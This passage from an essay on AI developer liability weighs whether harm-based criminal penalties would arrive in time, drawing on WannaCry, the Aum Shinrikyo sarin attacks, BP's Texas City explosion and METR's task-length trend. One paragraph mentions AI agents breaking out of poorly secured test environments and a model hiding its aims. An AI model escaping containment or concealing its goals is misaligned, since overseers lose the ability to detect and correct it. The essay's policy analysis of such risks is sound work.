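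Financial losses are fairly easy to prove, so they are the best basis for a harm-aggravated offence. Prosecutors could charge a developer if it had left out a required safeguard and a criminal had used its model to attack a company. But many of the experts expected the growth in losses to come from AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes. Punishing a developer for helping fraudsters would not necessarily make its models less able to shut down a power grid.

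Even when two attacks share a cause, the second may follow very quickly. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Less than seven weeks later, before any court could have punished anyone for WannaCry, NotPetya used the same flaw in Windows, among other methods, and did damage that US officials put at about $10 billion. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw before either attack.

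A smaller attack is likely to come before a catastrophic one if the weapon is a chemical, but this is less certain if it is a contagious disease. In June 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police at first suspected a local man, and they had still not caught the people responsible nine months later, when the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with the same gas and killed more than a dozen people.

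If a model had helped with an attack like the one in Matsumoto, prosecutors might be able to charge its developer with a harm-aggravated offence, if they could prove a breach and its link to the deaths. If the police arrested the plotters before the attack, prosecutors could charge the plotters with attempting it, but the developer would not face a heavier penalty because no one had been harmed. A foiled plot to spread a disease might be the only warning before a successful one.

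Small losses of control are likely too, and some have already happened in tests. A law that counted financial loss and covered recklessness would apply to a developer whose agents kept breaking out of poorly secured test environments, but not to one whose model was hiding its aims. Finding such a model requires looking for signs of danger before anyone is hurt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) proposes a framework for tracking these signs and reporting them to policymakers.

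### Whether punishment would come in time

Four years passed between Eric Roach's fatal fall at a DNRB building site and the company's final appeal. A court accepted BP's guilty plea to an environmental felony over the Texas City explosion, also four years after the event.

AI can change a great deal in that time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it reported that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and that progress might have sped up in 2024. Doubling every seven months would make the tasks more than 100 times as long in four years, and doubling every four months would make them about 4,000 times as long. Danger does not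 grow in proportion to task length, but the system in a court case would be long out of date by the final appeal.

The experts' forecasts support the same conclusion. If a major AI disaster happened in 2031 and the resulting case took four years, the case would end in 2035. In the survey's scenario of rapid progress, AI would already have matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

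Legal action can affect a company before any punishment is final. Directors may change their plans when investigators arrive, and lawsuits can follow an incident quickly, as when several states sued OpenAI about three months after the Hugging Face break-in. A civil court can also order a company to stop a dangerous activity long before a criminal court could convict it.

Pressure from investigators does not always work fast enough. In July 2005, four months after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a hydrogen fire there did $30 million of damage, although federal investigators had been working at the site since March. In April 2010, 13 months after the court accepted BP's guilty plea over the explosion, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling for BP and killed 11 people. A different part of BP was responsible for that well, so the case shows that punishing one part of a company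 may not make the rest of it safe, but not that the punishment had no effect on BP's refineries.

### Whether past warnings changed law or conduct

Disasters have often led to new safety laws, but companies have not always followed them. After several major chemical accidents, Congress required rules on process safety in 1990, and OSHA issued them in 1992. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the Texas City explosion would probably not have happened if the refinery had followed these rules. One study the rules required was 13 years overdue at the refinery.

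The explosion itself had more practical results. By the explosion's 20th anniversary, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had successfully closed 25 of its 26 recommendations, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). Many of the victims had been in flimsy trailers near the unit. In 2013, a refinery in Wisconsin began requiring blast-resistant trailers for contractors during maintenance, the Board reports. That refinery had an explosion in 2018, so the lesson about trailers had spread further than the lessons about preventing explosions.

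Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that shocks reliably lead to sensible laws. Their main example is COVID-19. Scientists still dispute whether it came from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone was reason enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 such research was continuing largely without restriction. They also think a disaster mainly helps people who already have a plan. They point out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to overthrow.

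*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* also argues against relying on small disasters to bring about regulation. According to a passage in the discussion of that essay, companies ignore warnings before industrial accidents because nothing terrible happens straight away, and people with a reason to carry on decide that the danger was exaggerated. A prompt penalty for a near miss would make the danger harder to dismiss, but a penalty that depends on harm would not apply to a near miss.

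Governments have sometimes acted on AI before any disaster. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed shortly before the suspension, gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is about three times the chance their answers imply for a major AI disaster by 2031.
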